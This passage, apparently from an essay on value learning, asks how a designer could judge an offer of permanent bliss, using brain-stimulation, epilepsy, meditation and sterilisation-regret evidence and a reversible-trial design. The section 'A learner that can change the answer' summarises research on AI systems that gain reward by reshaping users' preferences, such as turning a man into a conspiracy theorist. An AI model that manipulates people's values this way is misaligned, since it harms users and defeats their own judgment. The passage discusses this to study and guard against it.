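These people had felt the bliss and took risks to feel it again, so their choices are some of the strongest evidence that people want intense pleasure. People also skip epilepsy medicine for other reasons, such as side effects, and Åsheim Hansen and Brodtkorb say only that doctors should consider pleasant seizures as a possible explanation. But the woman who cut her dose said why she did it, and people don't repeatedly sit too close to a television by accident.

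But the patients may have wanted more than pleasure. Picard first thought bliss was the core of the experience, but detailed interviews suggested that a feeling of certainty comes first and the bliss follows from it. One patient told Gschwind and Picard that the experiences had confirmed that "there is something that surpasses us", and another no longer feared death. Picard mentions an atheist physicist who became a Christian. People who value a seizure as a revelation might have no interest in bliss that revealed nothing, and the offer is only that the person will feel as good as possible.

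The feeling of certainty also makes the patients' judgements harder to trust. Someone who feels that everything is self-evident will probably find it self-evident that the state is worth having, and some of that conviction may remain afterwards. Similar experiences can have lasting effects. Picard cites research in which people still had more positive attitudes to life and to themselves more than a year after a mystical experience on psychedelic drugs.

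More intense pleasure is not always better. One patient told Gschwind and Picard that the feeling grew stronger until it was unbearable and he lost consciousness. Like the German man at 5 volts, he seems to have reached a limit on how much pleasure he could enjoy. That might be a limit of his brain, which the offer would have to overcome to be perfect, or it might mean that "as good as a state can feel" is less intense than people imagine.

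Surgeons can sometimes produce ecstatic states with electrodes in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. Picard reports that this has worked in at least six people with ecstatic epilepsy. Inducing these states is much harder in people who have never had ecstatic seizures. In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues report three new examples in people with other forms of epilepsy, adding to the two already reported. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* suggests that differences in how people's brains are connected may explain why so few respond, and that induced bliss might one day help people with depression.

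### Meditation and opioids

Some people learn to produce intense pleasure without electrodes or drugs. By concentrating on a single object, meditators can reach a series of states of deep absorption that Buddhists call jhanas. Practitioners commonly describe the first states as intensely pleasant and the later ones as quieter, with calm eventually replacing pleasure. They also tend to say they can stop when they choose and don't crave the next session.

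Few people can enter jhana reliably in a brain scanner, so imaging studies tend to be tiny, and some have had only one participant. This research helps confirm that something unusual happens in the brain during jhana, but it doesn't measure how often people who can reach these states choose to do so, or what they give up to reach them.

If the practitioners' accounts are right, jhana involves a lot of liking and little wanting, nearly the reverse of the 1986 case. Jhana also seems to count against the view that people care only about pleasure. Someone who could feel wonderful at any time and cared about nothing else would presumably spend every available hour meditating, but most practitioners have jobs and families.

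Meditators may have other reasons for leaving jhana, though. Jhana takes effort and concentration, which nobody can keep up indefinitely, while permanent bliss would take none. Buddhist teaching also treats attachment to pleasure as an obstacle. Picard notes that in Hindu and Buddhist traditions a state of unity with all things is one step on a path, so a meditator who leaves a blissful state may be following instructions. And people who have spent thousands of hours practising how to let go of their desires are a poor guide to how everyone else would react.

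In studies, many healthy volunteers given opioids such as morphine have found the effects unpleasant. People with a history of addiction are more likely to enjoy them. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people who take prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem with them.

The volunteers' reaction, like a refusal of heroin, is not evidence that people would refuse bliss, because those who disliked the drugs felt no bliss. It is more useful as a warning that a person who loves heroin may describe its pleasures accurately and still be a bad guide to how it would feel to somebody else. Perfect bliss would feel good to everybody by definition, but a designer who tried to build it from one person's favourite state might make other people miserable.

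### Who gets into the record

All these reports come from small and unusual groups. The electrode patients had severe pain, anxiety, depression or epilepsy, and a person whose ordinary happiness is 2 out of 10 has more to gain from a change than most people. The meditators are people who found meditation worth years of practice, since most of those who found it dull or disturbing gave up before anybody could study them.

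Published cases are also a biased sample, because doctors write up cases that surprise them. Suppose 100 people have electrodes that give them intense pleasure, and ten of them become compulsive. If doctors publish half of the compulsive cases and one in thirty of the others, the journals will contain five compulsive patients and three contented ones. A learner trained on those journals would estimate the risk of compulsion at more than 60%, when it is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the case of the woman with the dial is famous partly because it is so extreme.

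Other cases go unreported because patients don't tell their doctors. Picard thinks doctors underestimate how common ecstatic seizures are, since patients struggle to describe them and fear being thought mentally ill. She has identified about 30 patients but published the cases of only ten. Patients who skip their medicine to keep having the seizures have another reason not to mention them.

Systematic records show that patients like those in the famous cases are rare. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* covers 500 people with epilepsy and about 10,000 points where an electrode touched the brain. After excluding responses that might have come from seizures, the researchers found that stimulation produced happiness in nine people, fewer than one in fifty, and fear in 16. The doctors were not looking for bliss, so the study doesn't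 show how often a deliberate search would produce it.

A designer who wants people to hear such reports before they answer should therefore include several kinds, because hearing only about the woman with the dial would put people off, while hearing only from Dostoevsky would attract them. The designer should also explain how each case differs from the offer. The table lists the main differences.

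| Case | Safe? | How long it lasted | Free of craving? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patient at 4 volts | No, it required surgery | Only during the test | Unclear, since he asked for more | Yes |
| Denys's patient | No, it required surgery | Until Denys switched it off | Unclear | Yes |
| Woman with the dial | No | On and off for at least two years | No | Yes, but she demanded the device back |
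| Heath's patients | No | During sessions | Disputed | Yes, when the current stopped |
| Ecstatic seizures | No | Usually under 30 seconds | Unclear, since some patients induce them | Yes, they end by themselves |
| Jhana | Fairly | While concentration lasts | Yes, according to practitioners | Yes |
| Opioids | No | Hours | Not for everyone | A single dose wears off |
| The offer | Yes | For life | Yes, since the person never lacks it | No |

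The offer is the only row in the table where the pleasure can't end. *What's in a "smile?"* describes a woman who half-smiled and felt euphoria when doctors stimulated an area near her nucleus accumbens, and both effects stopped when they turned off the current. Everyone else's pleasure in the table would also end, when a switch was turned off, a drug wore off or a seizure stopped. So when a patient says "I want more of this", a learner can't tell whether they want more of it without limit or only if it eventually stops. Both wishes lead to the same request while every pleasure is temporary, just as $p$ and $e$ give the same answer while pleasure and engagement are equal.

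## Running a reversible trial and judging its result

A designer who wants better evidence than other people's reports of intense pleasure could let people try a temporary version of the bliss. Someone might spend a year in it, come out, and only then decide whether to enter the permanent version.

A trial takes time, but what it teaches applies to every later year. In the two-feature example, with pleasure capped at 10 and $p$ and $e$ equally likely, acting on an answer that is right with probability $q$ is worth $5q - 3$ points a year more than staying in an ordinary life. Someone with 50 years left, whose answer is right 70% of the time, can expect to gain $50 \times 0.5 = 25$ points by acting at once. If a year's trial raises the accuracy to 90%, the expected gain is $49 \times 1.5 = 73.5$ points, even if the trial year adds nothing. A trial that reached the same accuracy would still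 be worthwhile if it lasted 33 years.

Economists know this effect from decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Waiting to learn more has value because a developer can always build later but can't restore the wilderness. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the net value of waiting. In the example, the quasi-option value is 49 points for someone who has already decided to wait, because acting on the old answer a year late would bring only 24.5. The net value of waiting rather than acting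 at once is 48.5 points, because the delay loses half a point.

But a year of perfect bliss may not teach people what they want.

### When everybody approves

Suppose the bliss makes everyone who enters it approve of it. Approval is then certain whether $p$ or $e$ is right, so the learner's belief stays at one half. Accepting the bliss gains 4 points a year in one case and loses 6 in the other, an average loss of 1 point a year. A learner that followed the approval would therefore lose 49 points on average over the remaining 49 years.

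The effect need not be complete to do damage. Let $b$ be the chance that the trial wins over somebody who doesn't want the offer, and assume that everybody who does want it approves. Following the trial's answer is then worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 6b = 2 - 3b$$

points a year. If the trial wins over half of the people who don't want bliss, this is 0.5, no better than the 70% answer they could have given beforehand. If it wins over two-thirds of them, the answer is worth nothing.

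Counting approvals doesn't reveal $b$. If 60 of 100 participants approve, perhaps all 60 already wanted bliss and the trial persuaded nobody, or perhaps only 20 already wanted it and the trial persuaded half of the other 80.

### Choosing to become somebody else

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this difficulty in choices people already face. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say it's wonderful, including one who had found the idea of drinking blood disgusting. They add that nobody can understand it without experiencing it. But the change may have altered what they desire, so it's unclear how much their word should count.

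Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't learn any other way and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. People can't decide whether to have one by imagining each future, because they don't know what parenthood will be like or how it will change them.

A trial deals with the person's ignorance of what bliss is like, but the experience itself might change their values. Paul warns that a choice can look reversible when it isn't, because nobody can erase the experience. For example, a participant could leave the trial on schedule but no longer care about seeing their sister.

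The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul, including that people know more than she allows about what such an experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination could extrapolate from babysitting. Paul answers that if the earlier experience was similar enough to parenthood, it had already transformed the person. If she is right, a sample of bliss similar enough to permanent bliss to be informative may also change the person.

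Another reply is that people can choose well without knowing what an experience is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems reasonable to look. Paul objects that someone who looks isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for them, and that an authentic choice requires them to value it for themselves. The example also helps the designer less than it seems to, because people who recommend bliss may do so only because it changed them.

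Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a group might combine its members' wishes. Suppose someone now rates permanent bliss 6 points a year below ordinary life but would rate it 4 points above once in it. Accepting scores higher only if their current values get less than 40% of the weight. If every year of life counted equally, this method would favor accepting for a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80, but not for a 35-year-old with the same expectation. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self as a stranger, and that it's hard to compare scores between selves.

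Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like and who one would become. That curiosity gives someone a reason to try bliss, but hardly a reason to try it permanently, since a month might satisfy it.

### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad later, and this usually works. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film. The reasoning plainly fails when a drug makes someone choose terribly and feel happy about it. In Harman's more interesting cases, it fails even though nothing has distorted the person's judgment.

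A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that the child exists. Harman argues that she should still wait. Her gladness will be reasonable because of a love she doesn't yet feel, so it gives her no reason to conceive now. If she waits and has a child in her twenties, she will probably love that child and be glad about that too. So if future gladness were a reason, she would have reason both to conceive now and to wait.

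A person's later approval of their choice is weak evidence about the offer for the same reason. Someone who accepts bliss will approve of having accepted, and someone who refuses may be glad ten years later because they have a daughter they wouldn't have had otherwise. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers the opposite pattern, in which a person would prefer to be single if married and married if single. In both patterns the preference depends on the choice, so it can't settle which choice was better.

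John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* suggests that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. These judges must be equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and if they disagree, the majority decides. A trial participant who has come out of bliss might qualify as a judge, but someone who has never felt bliss does not, and neither does someone who can no longer enjoy anything else.

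Mill believed that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate*, argues that Mill's evidence about what people prefer is inconclusive. Mill's explanation must be true of some people, but it also allows anyone to dismiss a judge who gives an unwelcome answer. A designer can avoid this by checking, before asking returned participants about bliss, whether they enjoy their friends and work about as much as they did before the trial.

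Mill's judges had never compared anything like the offer of permanent bliss. Mill thought a life of continuous rapture was impossible because exalted pleasure lasts only moments, or at most hours or days.

### A learner that can change the answer

A value learner that runs the trial may have an incentive to change what participants want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions change, partly because of what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has time for at least three showings, because the total is 0 after two and +100 after three.

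The same thing could happen with bliss. Suppose again that before entering permanent bliss, a person rates it 6 points a year below ordinary life, and that a year inside changes this to 4 points above. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies five of them to a choice covering 50 years.

| Ratings that count | Value of accepting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's rating at the time, year by year | 190 | Rewards the system for changing the person |
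| The final rating | 200 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The initial rating | −300 | Can lock in a mistaken view |
| The ratings the person would have had without the system | −300, if these would have stayed the same | Rules out improvements that the system could bring |
| All of them, with a veto for each | Refuse | May permit almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues show how relying on the initial rating can go wrong, even though it looks safest here. A therapy chatbot that learned a man's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

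They also point out that very different changes can produce the same ratings. A child who hates music lessons and grows to love them could have the same ratings as Bob. A designer therefore needs evidence about how the change happened, as well as the ratings, to tell whether a participant has learned something about bliss or been altered by it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. In a trial, volunteers who wait a year before entering could supply the baseline. But a cap on every change would stop people from discovering that they had been wrong about bliss. The cap would make more sense for choices that don't involve bliss, such as whether to give up a promotion to live near one's parents. If participants' choices shift much more than those of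 the people still waiting, the trial has probably changed more than their knowledge.

### Four times to ask

The same person can judge the bliss at four different times, and each answer has its own gap.

| When the person judges | What the answer can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before entering | What they want, given their present values | What the bliss is like |
| While inside | How it feels, and whether anything is wrong with it | Whether they would approve without its influence |
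| Just after leaving | How it compares with ordinary life, while the memory is fresh | Whether they liked it or merely crave it |
| A year after leaving | Whether the wish lasts once ordinary life has resumed | Exactly how the bliss felt |

Approval given during the trial is very weak evidence, because the bliss itself pushes people towards approval. Disapproval would be much stronger evidence, and would probably mean that the state is less than perfect. The days just after leaving are also a poor time to decide, even though people remember the state best then. The brain-stimulation patient asked his doctor for more happiness the day after feeling a 10 out of 10, and nobody can tell whether he would have asked a year later.

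The late answer is the best single guide, because by then any craving has had time to fade and the person can compare the bliss with their usual life. It isn't decisive, since a lasting change in their values would still be there. It is most convincing when it matches the answer they gave before entering. If someone refused beforehand but wants bliss a year after leaving, the designer should look at their reasons. Someone who says "I expected to be bored, and I wasn't" has corrected a mistake about the state. But the state itself may have produced a reason like "I don't mind losing my children any more", and the designer should record that as no answer yet.

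### Setting up the trial

The designer has to fix the exit date before the person enters, and nobody inside should be able to postpone it. Some participants will probably ask to stay, and bringing them out anyway is uncomfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem in dementia, where holding patients to their earlier wishes may be like holding them to another person's. But a participant who comes out of the trial can go back in later. If the designer let them stay, the person who had agreed only to a year would never get to judge it. Anyone who asks to leave early should be able to leave at once.

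The first visits should be short, perhaps an hour and then a weekend, with long gaps between them. Participants should rate how they feel during each visit, because people remember past happiness poorly. They also need to keep their memories of the bliss, because otherwise they would know no more afterward than before they went in.

Remembering the trial could make ordinary life seem drab. At 90% accuracy, half of all participants return to ordinary life for good. If that life is 1 point a year worse for each of them, the value of the trial falls from 73.5 to 49. If it is 2 points worse, the value falls to 24.5, slightly less than the 25 from acting at once. The designer should therefore follow up participants who refuse as carefully as those who accept, and stop the trial if their lives get worse.

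Participants should enter and leave several times, because a single visit might coincide with a terrible month at home. Repetition also helps to separate liking from wanting. If participants' ratings during each visit stay level while they become more desperate to return, craving is the likely explanation. Each return should also require a real sacrifice, such as missing a close friend's wedding for another week of bliss, whereas the electrode patients could ask for more current without giving anything up.

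A comparison with a lesser dose can show whether the procedure itself produces approval. Suppose some participants get a version at $(5, 0)$, which is slightly less pleasant than an ordinary day and has no engagement. The functions $p$, $e$ and their average all rate it below an ordinary life at $(6, 6)$. If these participants still want more afterwards, the procedure has changed what they want, or the designer has left something important out of the features. If they don't, the full dose may still change people's values through its intense pleasure, which this version lacks.

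A year after the last visit, the participant answers the four versions of the question about the permanent offer. Until then, nobody should let them accept the offer, however often they ask. Relatives can add useful evidence, since they may notice a change that the participant can't see.

### What no trial includes

Participants can leave every reversible trial, so no such trial can test permanence. Suppose somebody gains 4 points a year from the bliss and values being able to leave at $c$ points a year. Permanent bliss is then worth $4 - c$ points a year to them. They should accept it if $c$ is 1 and refuse it if $c$ is 5, but they would give the same answers in a trial in both cases because they could still leave.

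Longer trials don't solve this. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people ease into life-changing decisions and keep a way back where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A designer could follow her advice by extending trials from an hour up to ten years, but the final step to permanent bliss would still remove the way back.

A designer could tell participants that a trial was permanent and then end it. That would test whether people choose permanence when they believe it is real, but it would mean lying to them about the most important fact in the decision. It would also stop working once the first participants told others that the trial had ended.

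Someone who enjoyed the trial might be better off with a renewable version, in which they spend eleven months of each year inside and one month outside deciding whether to go back. They would get most of the bliss and could still change their minds. They would need some further reason to prefer the permanent offer, such as not wanting to decide again or dreading each exit, and a trial can measure that dread.

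The best evidence about permanence comes from irreversible choices people already make. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports on 11,232 American women in the CREST study who had their fallopian tubes closed between 1978 and 1987. The chance of expressing regret within 14 years was 20.3% for women who were 30 or younger when sterilised and 5.9% for older women. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, also found more regret among women sterilised younger.

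Early follow-up would have made regret look less common. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an earlier report from the same project, covered 5,022 women, of whom 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. These figures count women who felt regret at the time, while the later ones count anyone who had ever expressed it, which explains part of the increase. But people's lives also change, and GLOWM's *Sterilization* lists a new husband or the death of a child among the events associated with regret. A trial lasting a year or two would miss most such events.

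Regret also varied with the timing of the decision. Among the younger women, it was 22.3% for those sterilised within a year of their youngest child's birth, but 8.3% for those who had waited at least eight years. This supports keeping decisions about bliss well away from births, deaths and illnesses, though it doesn't prove that waiting prevents regret, since the two groups probably differed in other ways.

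Among the younger women, those who had never had a child had the lowest rate of regret, 6.3%. By Paul's argument, they might have known the least about what they were giving up. They may have had unusually firm wishes, or some could have loved being parents and never found out. In the second case, their lack of regret is weak evidence that they chose well.

The measured rate of regret also depends on which question a survey asks. GLOWM cites a 1982 survey in which 26% of sterilised women wanted more children but only 10% wanted to reverse the operation. A woman who regrets the operation after meeting a new partner may still have decided sensibly at the time.

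Even so, suppose that people who accepted the offer were wrong to do so as often as the younger women regretted sterilisation. Accepting would then be worth about 2 points a year on average, well above refusing, but one person in five would be in a state they hadn't wanted. Researchers could identify the women who regretted sterilisation by asking them, but nobody in permanent bliss would report regret.
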